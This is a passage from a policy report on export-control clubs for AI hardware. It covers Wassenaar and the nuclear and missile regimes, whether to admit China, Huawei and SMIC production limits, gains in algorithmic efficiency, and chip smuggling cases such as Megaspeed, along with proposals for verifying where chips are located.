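These arrangements lack some of what a club provides. Wassenaar's members report refusals only for items on its lists, so they have no duty to tell one another about exports that they control only nationally. The EU fills this gap among its own members by requiring officials to consult any member state that has refused an essentially identical sale in the previous three years, but no such rule links the EU with the United States or Japan. Countries that goods pass through are not bound by matching laws either. Western components still reach Russia through intermediaries in China, Hong Kong, the United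 Arab Emirates and Türkiye, itself a Wassenaar member, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by WorldECR.

### One club minus a member, or several small ones

Some Western officials and analysts would keep Wassenaar's lists and staff but continue without Russia. Others, including Reinsch, prefer "mini-regimes", each covering one technology and limited to the countries that produce it.

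Suppose every ordinary member of a club has a 1% chance of objecting to any proposal, independently of the rest. A club of 42 members would agree on about 66% of proposals, and a club of five on about 95%. If one of the 42 is a hostile state that objects to half of all proposals, the large club's rate drops to 33%. Removing that state would bring the rate back to 66%, and shrinking the club to five producers would raise it to 95%. In practice, friendly governments tend to object together rather than independently, which favours a small group of like-minded states even more.

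The drawback of a small club is weaker coverage. In the European Studies Unit's account of the experts' meeting in October 2023, supporters valued the flexibility of mini-regimes and their focus on states that can supply the goods. Critics thought that mini-regimes would fragment controls and provoke the states they targeted, and that members' widely differing interests would break the groups up over time. SWP compares a coalition that leaves out other suppliers to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany went around in 1940. This objection has less force for EUV machines, which only one company makes, than for 3D printers, which many countries produce.

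Starting a new general club would be slower. CSIS points out that many countries' laws refer to the Wassenaar lists, and that European governments worry about joining a body that openly targets China.

Wassenaar has also been useful despite its members' vetoes. A 2026 SIPRI paper notes that it gave governments a place to discuss the controls on quantum computers, chips and 3D printing that they later adopted on their own. Governments need a shared draft to work from if their national laws are to match. The United States has taken less part in that work lately. In March 2025 its Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings.

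### China, Pakistan and India

China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, after its behaviour had changed a good deal. In the 1980s it reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design, and in the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Pakistan thousands of magnets for centrifuges. In 1996, under the threat of American sanctions, China promised not to help nuclear plants that were closed to inspectors. The following year it joined the Zangger Committee and agreed to start no new nuclear projects in Iran. Western members hoped that membership would lock in these changes. Because the changes began before China joined, membership alone cannot explain its later restraint.

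China's reactor sales to Pakistan soon tested the arrangement. China had built one power reactor at Chashma in the 1990s and signed a contract for a second just before it joined the Group, whose rules allowed it to honour existing contracts. Its plans to build a third and a fourth became public around 2010. China said that an agreement from before 2004 covered them. The United States replied that China needed the Group to grant an exemption, because Pakistan did not accept inspection of all its nuclear plants. China never asked for one. It went on to build two much larger reactors near Karachi, and work on a fifth unit at Chashma began at the end of 2024.

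The new reactors are all open to IAEA inspectors, so China has kept to the weaker rule that applied before 1992. Other members raised the sales at meetings but could do nothing more. A state outside the Group would have been equally free to sell, but it would not have had to justify the sales to the members.

Russia had already stretched the rules in a similar way. In 2001 it supplied fuel to India's Tarapur reactors under the safety exception, which nearly every other member said did not apply. The United States then went furthest, with the exemption for India. In July 2005 President Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that their countries would open civil nuclear trade. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, and the IAEA's board approved the inspection agreement in August 2008.

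The Group took two meetings to agree on the exemption for India. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest, wanting trade to end automatically if India tested another bomb. China also raised doubts late in the talks but did not want to be the government that stopped the deal, and the Group adopted the exemption by consensus on 6 September. India has since bought uranium from several members and reactors from Russia. Chinese and Pakistani officials have cited the exemption ever since as proof that the Group relaxes its rules for countries Washington favours.

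In 2016 India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Pakistan applied a week later. China answered that the members should agree on criteria for all applicants outside the NPT before considering particular countries. This position is consistent, and it also protects Pakistan, because India could use the consensus rule to keep Pakistan out for good if it were admitted first. India has since joined the other three clubs, where China has no vote. The Group has admitted no new members since 2013.

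All three powers made an exception to the condition of supply for a partner. Washington got the others to agree first, whereas Moscow and Beijing relied on their own reading of the rules. On this evidence, a rival with a seat has to explain its sales to the other members and can veto new ones, but membership does not stop it from making a sale it badly wants to make.

### The club without rivals

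Brockmann's and Héau's accounts of 2022 and 2023 allow a comparison between the Australia Group and the three clubs that include Russia.

| Club | Rivals inside | Examples of list changes, 2022–23 | Public statement after the plenary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group | None | Four marine toxins and a chemical weapons ingredient added | Yes; condemned the invasion in 2022 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Russia, China | New heavy-water processes added; centrifuge entries adjusted | No agreement in either year |
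| Missile Technology Control Regime | Russia | Editorial changes and clarifications | No agreement in either year |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Russia | Submarine motors, supersonic technology and some electronics equipment added | Issued by the chair, so no consensus needed |

Without Russia as a member, the Australia Group could speak freely about the war in Ukraine, but its control list grew no faster than that of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where Russia is a member. Russia makes and exports nuclear equipment and loses nothing when the nuclear group tightens an entry on heavy water. It objects to new controls that are likely to be used against it. Admitting a rival therefore causes little trouble if the club restricts third countries, but a great deal if the controls apply to the rival itself.

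The Australia Group can also leave out Russia and China, two large chemical producers, because both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons and restricts trade in their ingredients. China's own export rules have also covered much of the Group's list since 2002. If an AI club left China out, no comparable treaty would cover it.

### The case for and against China in an AI club

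China applied to join the Australia Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and Wassenaar in the 2000s. SIPRI says members were still worried about Chinese exports of sensitive goods, and that China lost interest as the applications stalled. SIPRI now suggests members review those applications, partly in the hope that China would drop national controls that go beyond the agreed lists, but concedes that this would be very difficult at present. Members whose rare earth supplies China has just cut off may not want to reward it.

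The argument for admitting China to an AI club is that China can sell the goods the club would control. It designs and makes AI chips, though fewer and weaker ones than the United States and its partners, and it is building up its own chipmaking equipment industry. If the club refused a buyer on safety grounds, a Chinese company could take the order, and members could not hold China to a no-undercut rule it had never accepted.

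Rivals have cooperated as suppliers before. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the nuclear regime worked as collusion between the superpowers. The spread of the bomb hurt both, and each was willing to restrain the states under its influence so long as the other did the same. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up weapons programmes, and the Soviet Union took back spent fuel from the reactors it had built in Eastern Europe. In 1977 Moscow also told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. American satellites confirmed the report, and South Africa abandoned the site under pressure from several governments.

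Something similar could work for AI where Washington and Beijing fear the same third party. Neither wants a terrorist group to get help with a pathogen, or a small state to run a large cluster with no safety rules. Each could refuse to supply such a buyer and tell the other about suspicious orders.

The nuclear suppliers' rules did not limit the superpowers' own arsenals, but most of the developers that an AI safety club would want to restrain are in the United States and China. A club that copied those rules would leave both countries free to race each other in AI development.

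The other difference is that the Soviet Union did not need American reactors, whereas China wants American chips and Dutch chipmaking machines. China would therefore enter the club as the largest customer it had excluded. Members of the existing clubs may still refuse to sell to one another, so the United States could admit China and keep withholding EUV machines from it. But China would have little reason to accept that, and would probably ask for access as a condition of joining. Granting that access would defeat the purpose of a club meant to keep China behind.

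Under a consensus rule, China could also hold up each new entry on the list, as Russia reportedly has. It would have more reason than Russia to do so, since most proposals on chipmaking tools would concern machines that Chinese firms want to buy. Its officials would learn which orders the other members had refused and why, and those members could not count on being able to remove China later.

Whether to admit rival powers depends on what the club controls. A small club for chipmaking equipment works better without China, because the few states that make the equipment can decide quickly and China has nothing comparable with which to undercut them. A body that set safety conditions for large training runs would have to include China and its frontier developers. Governments could run both, although China may be slow to accept conditions from one while the other denies it equipment.

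### Talks, parallel promises and seats without a vote

After Donald Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). An agreement to withhold chips or models from third countries would be a much larger step than these talks. Within two months the Commerce Department had issued its rule against Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries' data centres, so the talks had not softened Washington's own controls.

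Rivals can also make parallel commitments, each announcing what it will do without signing an agreement. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each promised to withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons, and thousands were withdrawn within months. Nobody inspected the results, and American officials later complained that Russia had not done all it promised. For AI, each government could pass its own law against supplying large clusters to buyers that fail a safety check. Neither could veto the other's rules, and either could stop as soon as the other cheated. The weakness is that governments writing separate rules may disagree about what counts as cheating.

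In 1992 China promised to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime's guidelines, while remaining outside the regime, if Washington lifted sanctions. It repeated the promise in various forms until it published its own missile control list in 2002. American officials kept accusing Chinese firms of selling missile parts, and those complaints helped to keep China out when it applied to join in 2004. The promises probably reduced sales of complete missiles, which are easy to see, more than sales of parts.

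A state can formally adhere to a club's rules without joining, as India does with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's Guidelines. The Missile Technology Control Regime offers adherents briefings on changes to its control list and meetings with its chair, but no vote. By the end of 2023, only Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia had become adherents of the regime. The Australia Group had one adherent, Kazakhstan.

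India's experience suggests why a large state would want more. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group's members tightened their rules on enrichment and reprocessing equipment to exclude buyers that had not joined the NPT. India complained that this took back part of what it had won in 2008, but it had no vote.

A new club could avoid Wassenaar's problem by deciding at the start how to suspend a member. In January 1992 the states of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, which normally worked by consensus, agreed that they could act against a government without its consent if it was guilty of gross violations. They used this "consensus minus one" rule against Yugoslavia that summer. An AI club that admitted China could adopt the same rule, and China would presumably ask that it apply to the United States as well.

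## How long does the suppliers' leverage last?

China would accept a supplier club's conditions only while it needed the members' products. That need can shrink if Chinese firms learn to make the products themselves, or if AI developers learn to get the same results from fewer chips. A member government that expects to lose its leverage over a buyer soon also has less reason to give up sales now.

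### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's

The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places Huawei's Ascend 950PR AI chip somewhere between Nvidia's H100 and H200, behind the H200 in computing speed and memory bandwidth. Huawei compensates by linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 processors but draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems.

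In December 2025 TrendForce relayed a forecast that Huawei would have no chip better than Nvidia's H200 until the Ascend 960 arrived in late 2027. Huawei has since moved a version of the Ascend 960 forward to the first quarter of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. If Huawei keeps to that date, it will overtake the H200, which is already two generations behind Nvidia's best chip.

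Huawei does not publish its output, so outsiders have to estimate it. For 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report* cites an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 chips from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. For 2026 the range is wider. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, cite an estimate implying that all Chinese factories together will make fewer than 500,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H200. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market* gives Huawei's own target as 750,000 950PR chips alone. Park, in *The Great Decoupling*, mentions a ceiling of 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer, but considers it theoretical because Huawei lacks the memory to go with them. Some of Huawei's Ascend chips contain two dies, which accounts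 for part of the disagreement.

The estimates of total computing power are closer together. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* generously assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei would produce only 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, falling to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027 because Nvidia's output is growing faster. Epoch AI puts the 2026 figure at less than 4%. The two figures support each other less than they seem to, because the Council's is an upper bound and Epoch's is an estimate.

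Huawei can still lead its home market. Park reports that the broker Bernstein expects Huawei to take about half of Chinese AI chip sales in 2026, while Nvidia's share falls to 8%, from 39% two years earlier. Huawei says it already outsells Nvidia in China, but Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that the company gave no sales figures.

For now, most countries other than China could not simply switch to Huawei if a supplier club refused them AI chips. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company had no plan to export them on a large scale, because it could not meet demand at home. He said a few countries with urgent needs might get limited quantities. The AI Track cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Chinese suppliers will meet 86% of Chinese demand by 2030, which would still leave no surplus. Beijing might export some chips anyway to win influence,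 and Huawei has been exploring sales to Malaysia and Egypt.

### Fine patterns without EUV

Huawei depends on SMIC, which The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand* (2026) describes as the only Chinese foundry able to mass-produce logic chips on a 7-nanometre process. SMIC has no EUV machines. It ordered one in 2018, but the Dutch government never let ASML deliver it.

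An advanced DUV machine uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and one exposure cannot print lines that repeat much more closely than every 80 nanometres. The finest wires in SMIC's newest process, N+3, repeat every 32.5 nanometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *SemiAnalysis opens its own chip teardown lab*. SMIC builds up each fine layer in several passes, with extra masks and etching. An EUV machine, which uses 13.5-nanometre light, could print the same wires in one exposure.

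The extra passes take up machine time. Cnews.cz's *Čínská čipová technologie sílí* estimates that SMIC exposes such a layer at least four times, so the machine spends at least four times as long on it and prints fewer wafers a month. The extra passes also spoil chips, because each one must line up almost perfectly with the earlier ones and can leave defects of its own. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* warns that in the wiring layers the yield, the share of chips that work, can collapse suddenly once the errors exceed what the design tolerates.

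Small losses add up quickly over many passes. If each critical pass ruins 1% of the chips on a wafer, about 82% still work after 20 passes (0.99²⁰) and about 45% after 80 (0.99⁸⁰). The 1% is invented, but the results are close to the yields reported by industry insiders cited in Hindustan Times, who put SMIC's yield on advanced chips at about 40%, against a usual 80%. SMIC publishes no figure of its own. At 40%, it needs two wafers to get as many working chips as another factory gets from one, and each of its wafers costs more to make.

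SMIC has still made progress. SemiAnalysis took apart a Huawei phone chip made with SMIC's N+3 process and counted about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6 process. However, it found that N+3 does not match N6 on cost or maturity. TSMC began mass production with N6 in 2020, and phones with N+3 chips went on sale late in 2025.

David Dai of Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their patterns any further with the machines they have. Huawei's answer is to stack layers of circuits, and it aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. SemiAnalysis is cautious about that goal. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* explains that Huawei calculates density by dividing the number of transistors in all the layers by the area of the package alone. By that method, an AMD chip would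 already be well past Huawei's 2031 target.

### Memory and machines

Analysts disagree about what most limits China's AI chip output. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) blames a shortage of manufacturing capacity at SMIC. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* had forecast that this shortage would ease, with SMIC's capacity for advanced chips growing from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory the tighter limit on Huawei, even after counting its stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. These views are compatible if Huawei gets priority at SMIC and smaller designers have to wait.

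American export controls have cut Huawei off from the latest memory made by SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. The Ascend 950 is Huawei's first AI chip with memory of its own design, but the company has disclosed little about how much it can produce. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing tight supplies of components.

The outlook is worse for Chinese lithography. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that Chinese production of immersion DUV machines, the more advanced type, began in July. The summary of *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts output at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. At that rate, Chinese firms would need at least 68 years to replace the 340 or more DUV machines that Chinese factories are thought to own. Output will presumably rise, but Chinese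 factories will rely mainly on imported machines for years, so the suppliers' leverage depends heavily on parts and servicing.

A Chinese EUV machine is further off. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited a light source for one, switched off. The company claims an output of just over 15 watts and says it needs another three to five years to commercialise it. Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV* notes that ASML has used 250-watt sources in mass production since 2018 and is aiming for 1,000. The real gap is probably wider. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, Langdao seems to measure the power where the light originates, while ASML measures it after mirrors have collected the light. A complete machine also needs extremely precise mirrors and moving stages.

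Forecasts of when China will have a working EUV machine differ by years. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a state project in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but no chips. Beijing wanted working chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China's announcements of progress are partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless.

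Chinese toolmakers are doing better in steps other than lithography, such as depositing thin films. Bernstein estimates that their share of equipment sales in China has grown from under 10% in 2021 to 28% in 2026, and expects it to reach 52% by 2028. But a factory needs every kind of tool, so even at 52%, Chinese factories would depend on foreign suppliers if the remaining 48% included lithography.

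### Beijing's limits on the H200

When Washington agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, one argument for the sales was that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Beijing has since let in only a small number of the chips.

The United States had approved ten Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips by May 2026. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited quantities for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should use Chinese chips to run their models. ByteDance and Tencent received deliveries in August, after Chinese officials granted import licences case by case. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. By early November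 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to Reuters sources cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Later that month Nvidia stopped shipping the chips.

Tang and Tran describe reports that Beijing approved some imports only if the buyer also bought a minimum share of Chinese chips. They conclude that China would use the H200s as a stopgap while its own production grew, and that the sales were not changing its plans.

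Chinese companies wanted the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card that American rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. The companies therefore have the dependence that Nvidia hopes to preserve, but their government limits their access to the chips. A supplier cannot gain much by threatening to withhold chips that Beijing will not let in.

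The refusals may partly be a bargaining position. China might hope that appearing not to need the H200 will bring an offer of something better, and Beijing could still release the chips in Hong Kong. But leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek still do most of their training on Nvidia chips, even when they run the finished models on Chinese ones. China's remaining dependence is therefore greatest in frontier training, the activity a safety club would most want to influence.

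### The same result from less compute

Even if no new producer appeared, suppliers would lose some leverage as developers improved their training methods. Researchers measure these improvements by tracking how the compute needed to reach a given level of performance changes from year to year.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of how well a model predicts text. It found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of about 3 a year, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 5.3. An earlier study by OpenAI researchers found that the compute needed for a given level of performance in image recognition halved every 16 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's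 chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the rate for language models had reached about 4 times a year.

The table applies three rates of decline to the compute needed to train a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. If the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, after three years it is 10²⁶ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, slightly above the top of the study's range, it is 10²⁶ ÷ 6³, or about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The last column assumes a 90-day run on H100s that achieve 35% of their full speed, as in the earlier calculation of chip caps.

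| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After three years | H100s needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6,300 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,400 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 170 |

To put Toner's argument in numbers, the same run would take about 37,000 H100s today. At the middle rate, a company could train an equivalent model three years later with fewer chips than the Diffusion Rule would have let it buy without a licence in one year. Huawei's present output would be more than enough at any of the three rates.

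There is good reason to doubt that the fall will be so steady. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the past gains to the replacement of an older kind of neural network by the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That change saves far more compute in large models than in small ones, so developers with few chips may have gained less than the average suggests. Another change of that size may not come soon. However, the text-prediction scores leave out gains made after the main training run, such as those from training a model to reason through problems or to imitate a stronger one, and these could make the true fall faster.

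Better methods also help the developers with the most chips, who can use them to train more capable models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that the largest investors in compute would usually discover new capabilities first and others would reach them later. A follower that has a tenth of the leader's compute and learns the same methods can match a given model once the compute needed to train it has fallen tenfold. That takes 2.1 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 3) if the requirement falls threefold each year, and 1.3 years if it falls sixfold.

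If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps doubling every six months, the trend Ansari reports, it will grow from today's 10²⁶ FLOP to 6.4 × 10²⁷ in three years. On the same assumptions, that would take more than two million H100s, or fewer newer chips. Limits on power, buildings and money may slow the trend before then. But as long as compute grows this fast, the newest chips will remain valuable to anyone who wants to train at the frontier, while a club's power to stop any particular capability from spreading will fade within a few years.

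### Do controls speed up indigenization?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told American lawmakers in December 2026 that banning all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). He accepted that national security required some limits. ASML's finance chief has said much the same about the MATCH Act, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. Both companies earn money from the sales they defend, and China still accounted for 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Amodei, who wants to stop the sales, also has a commercial interest, because the company he runs competes with Chinese developers.

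There is evidence for the companies' claim. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* argues that export controls gave SMIC a captive market. Its factories ran at 68% of capacity in early 2023 and at nearly 94% in the second quarter of 2026, when its profit nearly tripled. In a June survey of 60 Chinese technology executives, firms planned to raise the share of their AI chip budgets spent on local products from 30% to 46% within a year. The evidence from SMIC is less clear than it looks, however, because the company said most of the new demand was for chips other than the main processors, such as parts that manage power.

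The companies also warn about what would happen to machines already in China. Hindustan Times quotes a pseudonymous lithography veteran who thinks that if ASML had to stop servicing its tools there, a Chinese rival could take them apart and study their data. Lost sales would also shrink the research budgets that keep foreign toolmakers ahead.

Supporters of controls reply that China was already committed to replacing foreign chips. Beijing set up a national chip fund in 2014 and set ambitious self-sufficiency targets in its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, years before the main American controls. Amodei expects China to develop its own chips in any case, and thinks selling to it in the meantime only gives it a boost. The limits on H200s support him, since Beijing kept pressing companies to buy Chinese chips after Washington relaxed its rules. Chinese state media agree, for their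 own reasons. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), a Global Times article, cites industry observers who call the shift to domestic chips irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls.

Much of this argument confuses two effects of export controls. They give Chinese companies a stronger motive to buy and build domestic products, but they also make those products harder to build. A ban on finished chips mainly strengthens the motive, because it sends customers such as Alibaba to Huawei. A ban on chipmaking machines mainly makes production harder, especially when the machines are difficult to copy. The worst combination for the suppliers is to refuse the chips and sell the machines, which is close to what they have done since the end of 2023. By one estimate, Chinese factories have more than doubled their stock of deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines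 since then, while the United States has restricted the best AI chips. Part of the growth in Chinese chipmaking that critics blame on controls therefore comes from machines that the controls still allowed.

SMIC's record suggests that the limits on chipmaking machines have delayed it. It was making 7-nanometre chips in 2022, about four years after TSMC, and reached the density of TSMC's N6 process about five years after TSMC did. That gap should have narrowed if the controls had sped SMIC up overall. It could have widened for other reasons, such as the greater difficulty of each generation, but the reported 40% yield suggests that the lack of EUV machines is a cause. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November that the new American rule on the use of chips in foreign data centres "sets everyone back in China".

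Forecasts of both slow and fast Chinese progress in chipmaking have a mixed record. Huawei's decision to bring forward the Ascend 960 undercut the estimate that it would not beat the H200 before late 2027. Ahn recalls that China announced a DUV machine with some fanfare a few years ago, but he has yet to hear of it in mass production.

### What happened to American satellites

Satellites are the best-known case in which American export controls helped foreign competitors. In the 1990s American companies launched some of their satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. After several launches failed, two of the companies helped investigate, and a congressional inquiry concluded that this had given China useful knowledge about missiles. In response, Congress put commercial satellites and their parts under the same strict export rules as weapons from 1999. A foreign manufacturer that used a listed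 American component needed the US government's permission to export the finished satellite, and could not launch it from China.

The European company Alcatel began to sell satellites that it advertised as free of export-controlled American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them from 2005. China also developed a large communications satellite and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela. According to American industry figures, the United States' share of the satellite market fell from about three-quarters in the mid-1990s to about a quarter ten years later. This history fits the Pentagon's 2007 finding that the export rules had encouraged foreign space industries. In 2012 Congress allowed the president to loosen the rules, and from 2014 most commercial satellites returned to ordinary export licensing, except for sales to China.

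The industry's figures probably exaggerate the effect of the rules. They start before 1999, and demand for satellites slumped after the telecommunications crash of 2000. Manufacturers also replaced controlled American parts less completely than their advertising implied. Thales Alenia Space dropped its line of satellites advertised as free of such parts in 2013, after it emerged that an American supplier had mislabelled some that were used in them.

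The competitors who gained most were in allied countries. European firms could already build whole satellites, so they had to replace only some components, and Washington had not persuaded their governments to adopt the same rules. A supplier club is meant to prevent this, and for EUV machines it could, because no company outside the club is ready to supply them. The satellite precedent is closer to the MATCH Act, which would give ASML and Tokyo Electron the same reason to design out American parts.

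Satellite buyers also disliked the licensing itself, which was slow and hard to predict. Conditions on AI chips could have a similar effect. Tang and Tran argue that each new requirement to monitor chips or report on users gives buyers another reason to want computing that no foreign government oversees, and so shortens the time in which suppliers can set conditions. A safety club would face this problem even with buyers who have no dispute with its members. It could reduce the problem by setting few conditions and keeping them stable, but it could not eliminate it, because its purpose would be to attach conditions that a buyer with its own supply could refuse.

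## What gets past a control on hardware?

A buyer that cannot get a licence has alternatives to waiting for factories in its own country to catch up. It may receive chips diverted from an approved buyer, rent time on chips in another country, or use a model that others have already trained. Each of these makes a refusal easier to bear, so a club can lose leverage even while its members honour every refusal.

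### Diverted chips

Researchers estimate smuggling from court cases, press reports and resellers' advertisements, so the ranges are wide. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. Most buyers did not yet have Nvidia's Blackwell chips that year, and smuggling since then could be much larger or smaller.

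The middle figure is roughly 50% to 70% of SemiAnalysis's estimate of the number of chips Huawei made in 2025, and most of the smuggled chips were probably better than Huawei's. It is also probably well under a tenth of what Nvidia sold worldwide in 2024. Smuggling is therefore small compared with suppliers' sales but large compared with China's supply of good chips, which may be why Belfield could call it relatively small while Horowitz and Kahn treated it as a serious weakness.

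Gomes cites an American case in which one smuggling network used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. That is around 4,600 chips if a chip and its share of a server cost about $35,000.

A much larger case, still open, involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. According to a Bloomberg figure in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. At the same assumed price, that would be about 130,000 chips, nearly as many as the think tank's middle estimate for all chips smuggled in 2024.

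American officials suspect that some of these chips went on to China. No court has found that they did, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and the Justice Department has since taken over the criminal inquiry. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related firms, including a Singapore company owned by Alibaba, on its Entity List. American companies now need a licence to supply them and will probably not get one. The listing is an administrative judgement about national security, which requires less proof than a conviction.

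Singapore's police suspect that false declarations were made about where some servers were going, and they are still investigating a company and six people. They found insufficient evidence that the company's former chief executive had committed such an offence, but gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company. Malaysia is investigating whether chips that entered the country were then re-exported.

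Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a closed congressional hearing on 1 December that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China". According to a Democratic congressman quoted in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), he accepted that some American AI chips had been diverted there but did not say that they were Nvidia's. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) reports that he had said for years that he was certain nobody was smuggling his company's chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang had a personal relationship with the former Megaspeed executive and that the scandal fuelled the push in Congress for stricter controls.

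The case also shows how a club could help. Singapore's police attributed the lack of evidence partly to the limited information they had received from the United States and other jurisdictions. Nvidia's decision to stop selling was a private one, so it would not have produced a denial notification even inside a club. The public blacklisting came almost a year and a half later. If members had shared suspicions about buyers as well as formal refusals, they could have warned one another much earlier.

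### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad carry a mechanism to prevent diversion. Eastland reports that the mechanism could be location tracking or inventory monitoring. The bill is part of the same defence package as the MATCH Act and was not yet law on 4 December 2026.

An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking the location of chips untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, customers whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can show American auditors where processors are. This makes the claim of infeasibility less convincing, although software that depends on a customer's cooperation is a weaker check than one built into the chip.

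A working location check would quickly show whether Megaspeed's servers are still in Malaysia, which is the main factual question about the company. It would help less with chips sold before the requirement took effect. A chip that stopped replying might be in China or might be broken, so somebody would still have to visit the building. If the chip were gone, the supplier could refuse the next order but could not recover the chip, so the check would probably deter a cloud company that expects to buy again more than a front company set up for a single shipment.

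Even a perfect location check would not show who was using a chip. Every chip would pass if Megaspeed's hardware never left Malaysia, even if Chinese customers rented all of it.

### Why renting was not an export

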